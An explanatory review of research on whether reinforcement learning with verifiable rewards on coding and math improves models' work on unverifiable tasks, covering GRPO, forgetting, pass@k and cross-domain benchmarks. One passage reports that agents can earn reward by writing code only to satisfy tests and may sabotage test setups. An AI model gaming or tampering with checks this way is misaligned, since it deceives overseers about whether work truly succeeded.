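# Does Training AI Agents on Checkable Coding and Math Tasks Improve Their Unverifiable Work?

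## How agents are trained on checkable tasks, and what transfer means

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). An agent is such a model with tools attached. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, the output goes back to the model as new text, and the model writes its next command. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, similarly defines agents as language models that use tools in a loop and act on feedback from their environment. The environment is whatever the commands act on, such as a folder of source code, a web browser, or a company's email.

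Developers increasingly train agents by reinforcement learning. They let the model attempt a task, score the attempt, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the current wave of this training began with o1, which OpenAI trained on math and coding problems with verifiable answers. These problems suit the method because a program can score an attempt at almost no cost.

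Most paid work, such as writing a legal memo, choosing a research direction or drafting a business plan, is unverifiable in the practical sense that no program can score it reliably and cheaply enough for training. Training on code and math transfers if it also makes an agent better at this kind of work. Transfer matters because developers can produce thousands of coding tasks but have no comparable supply of scored research ideas.

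### A training run from start to finish

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes one training run in unusual detail. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, and selected 7,249 tasks from public Python projects. Each task included a written description of a software issue, a snapshot of the code, and tests that a correct fix would pass. The agent could search files, edit lines, run commands and read the results. When it issued a "submit" command, the attempt ended and a program ran the tests. The program returned 1 if they passed and 0 if they did not, with a deduction for attempts that took too many steps.

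The test suite here is the verifier, the general word for any program or answer key that scores an attempt. Training against a verifier goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, which also gives the standard definition. For a prompt x and an answer y, the verifier v(x, y) returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the average of

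v(x, y) − β · KL

where KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. The older recipe has the same shape, but with a reward model (a network that learned to score answers from human preferences) where the verifier now stands.

Golubev and colleagues started with a model that solved 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Its main problem was badly formatted commands, so before using reinforcement learning, they ran it ten times on each training task, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, and trained it to imitate those. This raised its score to 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. Some of the total gain therefore came from learning to operate one particular set of tools, and there is little reason to expect that part to help elsewhere.

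### One update, worked through

The rule that turns scores into changes in the model is, in many published runs, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and the arithmetic is short. Let the agent attempt the same task eight times, and suppose two attempts pass. The scores are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

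advantage = (score − group mean) / standard deviation

A passing attempt gets about +1.73 and a failing one about −0.58. Training changes the model's weights to make tokens in passing attempts more likely and tokens in failing attempts less likely, in proportion to those numbers. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain by pushing a token's probability further from its old value. GRPO estimates the model's expected performance on the task from the group of attempts, whereas the older method needed a second network to do this.

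*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes repeating this process over 10,400 training steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step.

Rare successes count for more. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65. If none passes, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Golubev and colleagues drop such groups. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

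### Why the lessons might travel, and why some should not

This form of GRPO applies one advantage to every token of an attempt, because individual steps aren't graded. In a passing attempt of forty commands, the first look around the folder, the plan, a mistaken edit, the test run that exposed the mistake, the repair and any pointless detours all get the same +1.73.

Training can separate useful steps from the rest only through repetition. If, in the eight attempts above, the agent reran the tests before submitting in both passing attempts and three of the six failures, that habit's total would be 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.73. If it also wrote long comments in one passing attempt and three failures, that habit's total would be 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about zero. This tally is crude because real updates act on tokens and a habit can take many wordings. Over thousands of tasks, training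 reinforces the habits that appear more often in attempts that pass than in attempts that fail.

The main reason to expect transfer is that many of the habits that go with passing checkable tasks aren't specific to code. Making a plan, checking a result before relying on it, and noticing an error and backing out of it could also help a person drafting a contract. A survey of the field, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), lists planning, tool use, memory and reflection among the abilities that reinforcement learning can train. DeepSeek reports that it rewarded only correct final answers and a required layout, without constraining how the model reasoned. Over training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer and began to include self-checks and alternative approaches.

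But the tally doesn't reflect why a habit goes with passing. An agent that works out what the tests check and writes code only to satisfy them will get positive advantages, just as it would for an honest repair. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from this kind of training, warns that an agent with unrestricted command-line access will try dangerous commands. It recommends a filter, partly to keep the agent from "winning" by sabotaging the test setup. If good habits can carry over to other work, there is no obvious reason why gaming the tests could not.

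### Four distances

People use "transfer" for several quite different leaps, and a result about one of them may say little about the others.

The most familiar kind of transfer is to a new subject, such as from algebra to contract law, with the same format of one question and one answer. Transfer to a new environment keeps the subject but changes the tools and what the agent sees. For example, an agent that learned to fix accounting software from a command line may struggle to do the same company's accounts through a web page.

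Tasks also differ in length. Golubev and colleagues point out that most earlier reinforcement learning on language models used single-turn problems, in which the model produces one answer with no intermediate response from the environment. Their own agent had to stay coherent over dozens of steps and received a single score at the end. A project of several weeks requires coherence for much longer, and mistakes have more time to compound.

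The last difference between the training tasks and unverifiable work is the kind of reward, meaning what counts as good. A coding task rewards an agent for passing tests. A reader wants an essay to be correct, but also clear, well judged and not too long, and an agent can pass every test without having practiced those other qualities.

An agent that has trained on bug fixes and then has to write a market-entry plan crosses all four at once. Published results usually cross one or two, and sometimes not very far. *DeepSeekMath* trained a model by reinforcement learning on two sets of English math problems and classed every other benchmark as out-of-domain, meaning unlike the training tasks. Scores rose from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8% on two of those benchmarks, which is real transfer, although both were still sets of math problems, written in Chinese.

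### Costly to check, or open to dispute

"Unverifiable" also covers two situations. Some work has a right answer that is slow or expensive to find, such as whether a proposed drug helps patients, which a trial will settle in a few years. With other work, competent judges read the same thing carefully and still disagree about whether it is good. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It lists "objective truth", meaning that everyone agrees what a good solution is, as a separate property from speed of checking.

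DeepSeek ran into both problems. Software engineering tests took so long to run that the company did little reinforcement learning in that area, and it reports no huge improvement there over its previous model. For writing, it could not build a dependable reward. Faster computers and better engineering help with slow tests but not with writing, where there is no agreement on what to reward.

The difference matters for evidence as well as for training. If an agent's drug candidates improve, trials will eventually show it, whoever runs them. Whether its essays have improved depends on who judges them, and a second panel of readers may see no change. Much real work includes both kinds of task. In a business plan, the sales forecast can be checked after a year, but sensible advisers will keep disagreeing about whether the owners should choose growth or a quiet life.

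### Putting a number on it

A gain on the target task is hard to interpret by itself, because six points may be nearly all that direct training could have achieved, or very little of it. The transfer share is a more useful measure. It is the gain on the target task from training on other kinds of tasks, divided by the gain from training directly on the target kind.

In an example with invented numbers, a base model scores 40 out of 100 on legal memos. After training on code and math, it scores 46. A second copy of the base model, trained for just as long on legal memos, scores 60. The transfer share is 6/20, or 0.3, which means training on code and math produced 30% of the gain from training on legal memos. If the first copy had dropped to 36, the share would be −0.2.

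The ratio is unreliable when direct training gains little. If the gain is only two points, a one-point change in either score can change the ratio by half or more. For unverifiable work, the denominator is also uncertain, because direct training on a task like writing legal memos needs a stand-in for a verifier, such as a reward model or a rubric (a written list of criteria that a grader applies). If the stand-in is poor, direct training gains little and transfer looks better than it is. If the final test uses much the same grader as the training did, direct training looks too good and transfer looks too weak.

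### What kind of evidence can show transfer

The easiest comparison is between a released model and its base model, and it captures training at full scale. But developers usually combine several kinds of training, so this comparison rarely isolates the effect of one. DeepSeek published two models trained from the same base. It trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards alone, while R1 also had example answers to imitate and, late in training, reward models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of conversational answers, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6. DeepSeek's scores for the intermediate stages show that most of the gain came after it added other training. Comparing only R1 with its base would wrongly credit that gain to math and code.

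In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small model with the same optimizer and 5,000 prompts per run. They varied the source of the prompts (math, questions from many fields, or open-ended chat) separately from the reward (a verifier or a reward model). When two runs differ only in the reward, the reward is the natural explanation for any difference in results that is larger than chance. Controlled runs like these are the best evidence for a causal claim, and calculating a transfer share requires them. However, these runs were small. The main model has 4 billion parameters, each run on it took about three hours on one eight-processor machine, and it gave single answers of at most 3,072 tokens. The experiment tests transfer across subjects and types of reward, but not transfer to long tasks in unfamiliar environments, which is where the practical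 interest in agents lies.

Outsiders can't tell whether skills transferred in the leading commercial models, because they don't know what those models were trained on. The models got better at reports and spreadsheets after developers put heavy effort into code and math, but they may also have been trained on office work directly. Epoch AI notes that developers have widened the range of training tasks since o1, and cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor and AI research firm, describes environments modelled on Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. A new model that handles a sales database well may therefore have practised on one, rather than carrying the skill over from coding.

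The mixtures also differ between companies. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) interviewed Chetan Rane, who runs agent and environment products at Scale AI, a supplier of training data to several developers. Rane said that some laboratories now concentrate on coding, others on business customers and others on consumers. He also said that "some amount of generalization happens" but that there are "fundamental limitations". His job puts him in a position to know, but Scale AI sells environments and would benefit if every kind of task needed its own.

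Nobody outside a company can tell how much of a model's gain came from transfer and how much from direct practice without knowing which tasks it was trained on and how much of each. Improvement in research or writing across commercial models is therefore compatible with almost any amount of transfer, including none. But if models kept improving at code while their research or writing did not, transfer and direct practice together would have achieved little, unless some other part of the training was lowering the scores. That trend could set a rough upper limit on transfer.

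## How training on math answers changes the rest of a model

Researchers can get around the secrecy about training mixtures by training an open model only on math. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and also audited more than 20 open models already trained for reasoning.

The researchers used twelve benchmarks. Four test math, and four test other reasoning (coding, graduate-level science, planning, and exam questions for health specialists). The remaining four, which the researchers call non-reasoning, test conversation about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following instructions (IFEval), and telling facts from fabrications (HaluEval). A program can score all twelve, so even the non-reasoning tasks differ considerably from writing an essay or a business plan.

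### The audit

Huan and colleagues report that most models that had become good at math had not carried the improvement over to other tasks, but that models trained by reinforcement learning (RL) transfer well. Both findings hold because nine of the 15 models in their published breakdown had learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers, often written by a stronger model. The other six had learned by RL. All nine SFT models got worse on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six RL models got better. The methods differed much less on reasoning tasks outside math, where eight of the nine SFT models and all six RL models improved.

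"Better" and "worse" here refer to a ratio that the researchers call the Transferability Index. For each benchmark they compute the relative gain, (new score − old score) / old score, and average it within each group. Then

index = 100 × (average relative gain in the group) / (average relative gain in math)

Unlike the transfer share, the index doesn't compare the gain with what direct training on the target tasks would have achieved, so an index of 30 doesn't mean 30% of the possible improvement.

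Relative gains also become very large when the old score is near zero. The highest non-reasoning index in the audit, 104.5, belongs to a model with 1.5 billion parameters that went from 0.3 to 1.3 on CoQA and from 1.1 to 2.1 on HaluEval, while its other two scores fell slightly. The index can also understate a large loss. DAPO-Qwen-32B, the one RL model that got worse, fell from 83.8 to 59.8 on IFEval and from 52.1 to 25.5 on HaluEval, but its index is only −6.8 because its relative gain in math was so large.

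The models also had different starting points, so the audit alone can't show that the training method made the difference. All six RL models started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from versions already trained to follow instructions, so those seven had more of that ability to lose. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scores 47.4 on IFEval as a base model and 80.0 after instruction training. DAPO's base model scored unusually high on IFEval, and its score fell after RL.

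### The same problems, two kinds of training

For a fairer test, Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 math problems. For SFT, they had a larger model write solutions and kept those that reached the right answer. They did this twice, once with the larger model reasoning at length before answering and once without. For RL, they used GRPO and supplied only the correct answers. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training ran for 140 steps with no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

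| Benchmark | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (math) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (health exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
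| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (fabrications) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The average score across all four math benchmarks rose from 27.7 to 53.8 with RL and to 49.8 with SFT on long reasoning. On other reasoning benchmarks, the average score rose from 30.2 to 51.0 with RL and to 45.3 with SFT. The paper prints 60.0 for that RL average, but its four scores average 51.0.

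Much of that second rise comes from the planning benchmark. The base model scored 10.7 on it, which is lower than random guessing would score on four-option questions. The model was probably failing to answer in the required form, which every kind of training fixed. Without the planning benchmark, RL raised the average from 36.6 to 46.2, while SFT on long reasoning raised it only to 37.5. The gains in coding and science are the best evidence here that practice on math answers helps with another subject.

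RL raised the average score on non-reasoning tasks from 45.7 to 53.2, but most of the gain came from CoQA. Without CoQA, the index would drop from 29.3 to about 5. The instruction-following score barely changed, going from 69.2 to 70.0, so training preserved that skill rather than improving it.

The SFT models did badly, averaging 21.1 and 29.0, but they probably hadn't forgotten what they knew. One scored 2.3% at judging whether statements were fabricated, far below the score expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read.

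### Measuring the drift

Huan and colleagues then looked for signs of the difference inside the models. They ran the same questions through each model before and after training and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. They used principal-component analysis to find the directions in which the activations varied most, and kept two of them. They averaged the model's position along these two directions over all layers and measured how far training had moved that average.

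On math questions, the RL model moved 8.5 units, and the SFT models moved 19.2 and 21.4. On non-reasoning questions, the RL model moved 36.9 units and the SFT model with long reasoning moved almost the same distance, 38.2. Distance is evidently a poor guide to damage, because the RL model had improved on those tasks while this SFT model had lost more than half its score.

RL and SFT differ more clearly in how they change a model's word choice. The researchers took text from a trained model and checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token. On average, a token ranked about one place lower in the base model than in the RL model, and 10.6 places lower than in the SFT model without long reasoning. When asked for a resignation email, the RL model produced 14 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. An SFT model produced 158, including repeated uses of "Wait" and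 "Hmm", and wrote more than 3,000 repetitive tokens about what the instructions meant. Longer answers inflate the count because they have more tokens that can shift, but the SFT model had clearly carried its habit of deliberating over math into a task that didn't call for it.

### Why a model's own attempts disturb it less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied forgetting directly. They trained a small instruction-following model on math, science questions or tool use, trying dozens of settings each for RL and SFT to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. RL left scores on six older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them.

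The explanation starts with where the training text comes from, which in RL is the model's own attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 20% of its attempts, by method B in 4.9% and by method C in 0.1%, and fails in the rest. If RL removed every failure and changed nothing else, the model would use A about 80% of the time and B about 20%. If the model instead learned from a teacher that always uses C, it would have to abandon its usual methods for one it almost never tried.

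KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. It is ln(1/0.25), or about 1.4, for the RL solution, because a quarter of the original attempts were correct, and ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9, for the teacher's solution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this kind of RL ends at the fully correct solution closest to the starting model.

The same thing happens token by token. Under SFT, the push on a token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token at 90% gets a push of 0.1, and a token at 1% gets 0.99. A teacher's text can contain many tokens to which the student gives low probability, some of which reflect only style. When a model writes its own text, it picks a given 1% token about once in a hundred chances, so large pushes are rare. The model uses the same weights for math and for email, so large changes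 made for one can affect the other.

That last step is the least certain, because Shenfeld and colleagues have no detailed account of how a large shift on a new task disrupts old knowledge. They do have good evidence that larger shifts go with more forgetting. In a toy image-recognition task, KL on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in activations explained about half. In language models, KL explained 71%.

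They also tested which part of RL limits forgetting. A model trained only on its own correct attempts forgot roughly as little as one trained with GRPO, which also learns from failures. A model trained on correct and incorrect examples from outside sources forgot roughly as much as one trained with SFT. In the toy task, the researchers could work out which correct labels were closest to the original model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. Forgetting therefore seems to depend mainly on how far the examples are from what the model would have written. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, in its 2026 ICML version, also identifies on-policy training, which means training on a model's own output, as the key to transfer, whether the method is RL or supervised.

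Staying close to the original model explains why RL does little damage, but it gives no reason to expect gains elsewhere. In *RL's Razor*, training on math, science or tool use barely changed scores on the older benchmarks, which included coding, instruction following and general knowledge.

### Whether imitation really fails to generalise

The idea that RL generalises but imitation (SFT) doesn't comes in large part from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which tested models after changing the rules or visual appearance of their training tasks. The models trained with RL handled the changes better than those trained only with SFT. However, the RL models had also been trained with SFT first, and needed it to keep their output in a stable format.

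*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used invented biographies and found a similar difference between the roles of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). Models trained to imitate answers to questions that required combining remembered facts with new text scored 90% on familiar cases and 18% on novel ones. RL closed the gap, but only in models that had already learned the component skills through SFT.

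*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revisited the Qwen3-14B experiment, training the same base model to imitate about 20,000 long math solutions. After one pass through the data, math scores had improved a lot, while scores in other subjects had improved little or fallen. Huan and colleagues had found much the same, but had stopped training after one and a half passes. As training continued in the new study, scores outside math dipped, then recovered, and after eight passes were well above the base model's. Coding rose from 37.5 to 55.1, science from 44.1 to 63.3 and instruction following from 64.2 to 68.9.

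What the models imitated also mattered. Ren and colleagues trained one copy on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, which takes almost no knowledge, only trial and error and backtracking. The model's science score still rose from 44.1 to 53.0 and its coding score from 37.5 to 43.8, although its instruction following got slightly worse. This is some of the clearest evidence that working habits can transfer to other subjects. The effect of training depended on the model, however. A 1.7-billion-parameter version trained on the full math data gained little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the solutions without learning the skill.

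Ren and colleagues compared SFT and GRPO using the same problems and the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, while results on general tasks were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because they did not match total computing power and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause of the gap in the training data, and proposes filtering the examples that vision-language models imitate. The claim that RL generalizes better than SFT is too simple. Shenfeld and colleagues measured what an instruction-trained model loses, whereas Ren and colleagues measured what a raw base model gains, and SFT can plausibly do badly on one measure and well on the other.

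The two Qwen3-14B experiments also report different scores for the base model. Huan and colleagues scored it at 60.4 on MATH500 and 29.7 on coding, while Ren and colleagues scored it at 77.8 and 37.5. The RL model's 40.6 on coding is about 11 points above the first coding baseline and 3 above the second. A base model's score depends heavily on how evaluators prompt it and how long they let it write, so some of the apparent transfer may be the trained model finishing its answers in the right format.

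### New skills, or old ones made reliable

How much a base model can already do is also at the centre of a larger dispute. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

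Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 2% to 45%, which makes the model far more useful. But the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 50%, because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

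Yue and colleagues found this pattern in math, coding and visual reasoning. RLVR models scored higher than their base models when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its RLVR counterpart at k = 128. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

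A model can reach the right number by luck despite bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 successes. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, did extend the range of problems that a model could solve. Imitation may disturb a model more because it can add something the model didn't already have.

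*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) adds that even a single-attempt score depends on more than what a model knows, because every attempt has a token limit. A trained model may score higher because it finishes in time. The study counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. Such gains were rare, even though this test can overcount them, since a model that fails eight times may succeed on the hundredth. Similarly, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that on plain factual questions, one or two attempts after RL recovered as many correct answers as 16 to 32 attempts before it.

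Other results suggest that RL can extend what a model is able to do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents with tools. In one of three task categories, the base model did slightly better on a single attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%, but the trained agent overtook it at around four attempts and led by four points at 64. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found, though a four-point lead in one category is weak evidence for a general claim. The same training made no consistent difference on math problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond its base, if the training follows a curriculum.

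*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, all N steps succeed with probability p^N. At 90% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about once in 200 attempts. At 99%, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The agent has learned no new steps, but it can now finish a task it almost never finished before. On this account, much of the disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that models may learn to combine skills from their original training, but that it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. A review of the field, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved.

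### What each answer implies for transfer

If RLVR mainly makes existing skills more reliable, it should improve other work only where that work uses those skills, and the model's original training should limit the gains. For example, practising algebra would not enable a model to write a sound market-entry plan if it had never produced one before. This would fit Hu's (2026) finding in *Breaking Barriers* that gains generalise inconsistently across domains.

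A model's best work may still be much better than what people get from it now. With code, a developer can draw 200 attempts and use tests to pick one that works. That isn't practical for legal memos, because a lawyer would have to read all 200, so the first attempt matters most. Raising the share of good first attempts from one in thirty to one in two would be a large improvement, even if the model had learned nothing new. But that would require training on math to improve memos too, which the pass@k experiments on math and code don't test.

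If RLVR creates new skills, it could improve a model more than if it only made existing skills more reliable, but the new skills may not transfer to other kinds of work. A new way to search for a proof could be a real discovery but useless for writing a business plan. Better reliability at small steps seems more likely to transfer, because reading a source correctly and noticing a contradiction matter in almost any long piece of work, and small improvements at each step compound.

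## From math and code to law, medicine and finance

Few of the results so far go beyond math, science and code. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning in one subject improves a model in others, including law, medicine and finance. They sorted 16 benchmarks into math, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning. The last group covers medicine (PubMedQA and MedQA), law (LegalBench), finance (FinBench) and checking factual claims (TabFact).

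The researchers call math and code structured because solutions follow deterministic steps in a precise notation. They call the knowledge subjects unstructured because those problems need background knowledge and interpretation and have no fixed sequence of steps. They conclude that gains carry over between structured subjects but not from structured subjects to unstructured ones, though their detailed scores support only part of this conclusion.

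### Eighteen released models

The researchers searched Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for reasoning models whose makers had disclosed their reinforcement-learning data. They found 18 and compared each with the model it was trained from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

The models varied enormously around those averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own subjects, and six improved outside them. DeepCoder-1.5B, trained on code, gained 4.6 points on code and 4.0 elsewhere. At the other extreme, Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, which practises on coding problems it makes up itself, gained 30.12 points on code and lost 23.31 elsewhere. (An appendix puts that loss at 38.80.)

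This apparent collapse depends on how the researchers averaged the scores. Their measure is

change = Σ N·R·(new accuracy − old accuracy) / Σ N·R

where N is the number of questions in a benchmark and R is the number of times the model attempted the set. Large benchmarks therefore dominate. If a model loses 10 points on a benchmark of 9,000 questions and gains 10 points on each of eight benchmarks of 500, the formula gives a loss of 3.8 points.

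The 7B coding model improved on six of its nine out-of-domain benchmarks, including a rise from 11.4% to 80.1% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. But it fell from 61.7% to 17.5% on LegalBench, which must carry at least 40% of the weight for the average to be so low. Weighting the benchmarks equally gives an average gain of 14 points, so although the legal loss is real and large, scores did not fall across the board. Many of the gains are doubtful, because the starting model was probably failing to answer in a form that the grader could read. Although built for coding, it scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of easy programming problems.

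The researchers also report an odds ratio, which divides a model's odds of answering correctly after training by its odds before. A model that answers a fraction A of the questions correctly has odds of A/(1 − A). Going from 50% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.5, and going from 90% to 95% gives 2.1, so the same gain in points raises the ratio more near 100% than near 50%. They pool this ratio over a group of benchmarks and test whether it differs from 1. DeepCoder-1.5B has ratios of 1.45 on code and 1.18 outside code, both statistically significant. The test accounts for luck on individual questions but not for variation between training runs.

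### One small model, trained three ways

For a controlled comparison, Hu and colleagues used the same GRPO settings to train three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Each copy was trained on 40,000 problems from a different area (math, code or knowledge-intensive reasoning).

| Benchmark | Before | Math training | Code training | Knowledge training |
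|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 (math) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
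| TabFact (claims) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |

Across all the tasks outside its own area, none of the three copies made a statistically significant gain, and the math and code copies got significantly worse. Math training helped with code, but code training didn't consistently help with math. Legal scores hardly changed. In medicine, all three copies improved on one benchmark and got worse on the other, and in finance they all got worse.

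The copy trained on knowledge problems also got worse at the knowledge benchmarks, even though its average reward rose by 71% during training. It evidently learned something, but not what those benchmarks test. The transfer share isn't meaningful here because direct training produced a loss. The experiment can't show that math practice misses gains that practice in law or medicine would have produced, since that practice didn't work either.

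Some of these differences may also be noise. In a follow-up, the researchers extended math training to two passes through the data and tested the model along the way. After one pass, it should have matched the math-trained copy in the table, but it scored 30.8 on MedQA instead of 23.3, which turns a loss into a gain. On MATH-500, another math benchmark, it scored 72.6 instead of 87.1. Because two versions of the same run can differ by this much, a change of a few points on one medical or financial benchmark is weak evidence.

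The researchers repeated the math training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and the model gained 3.96 points in math and lost 1.27 elsewhere, close to the original gain of 3.13 and loss of 1.81. With a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gains were 6.47 points in math and 1.41 elsewhere. They treat this as confirmation because the change in math was about five points better than the change elsewhere each time. But the Llama model's gain outside math was statistically significant. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1 to 53.5. Math problems can't have taught it medicine, so training probably helped it use or express what it already knew.

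Longer training widened the gap. After 100 steps, the model had gained 1.74 points in math and lost 0.31 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.72 and lost 1.47. The loss outside math is small, but further training did not help there even as it kept improving math.

### Do shared reasoning patterns explain the results?

Hu and colleagues argue that skills transfer between subjects that share patterns of reasoning. To test this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 problems from the benchmarks, and had GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning as one of eight types, such as planning, setting up the problem, carrying out a step or verifying. They then compared the mix of steps between subjects using the Jeffreys divergence,

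J = Σ (p − q) · ln(p/q)

where p and q are the shares of one type of step in the two subjects. If planning makes up 20% of the steps in one subject and 10% in another, it adds 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. Identical mixes give zero.

The divergence was smallest between math and code, at 0.18, compared with 0.29 between math and knowledge and 0.69 between code and knowledge. This fits the claim that math and code resemble each other, but it explains little else in the results. By this measure, math training should carry over to knowledge subjects better than code training does. But on an unweighted average of the five knowledge benchmarks, the math-trained copy lost 1.4 points and the code-trained copy only 0.8. The divergence is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why math training helped with code but code training didn't help with math.

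In another one-way result, training on unstructured subjects improved math. The researchers suggest a separate explanation for this, that unstructured reasoning is broad enough to contain the components of structured reasoning. Their controlled run supports this modestly, with gains of about one point or less on three math benchmarks and 4.4 points on AIME. The gains in released models look larger, at 21.40 points on math and 12.16 on code. But the two models trained on finance don't follow the pattern, and one of them, Fin-o1-14B, fell from 67.5 to 22.1 on AIME. A model listed as trained on instruction following rose from 2.9 to 56.2 on the same test. Instruction-following training is unlikely to explain that gain, and the comparison includes any other training that came between the two models compared.

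Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, offer a different explanation, based on the model's original training. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects. Scores in math, code and science improved even when the model had practised a different subject. Scores on logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables improved much less unless the model had practised them directly. The researchers suggest that models have already read a great deal of math, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning will draw out their ability in those subjects.

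This would also explain why math improved after training on knowledge problems. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which some models got better at math even when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong. If meaningless rewards can raise a math score, a small rise after training on knowledge problems is weak evidence of shared reasoning. But their six subjects don't include law or medicine, and they didn't measure how much text on each subject the models had been trained on, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

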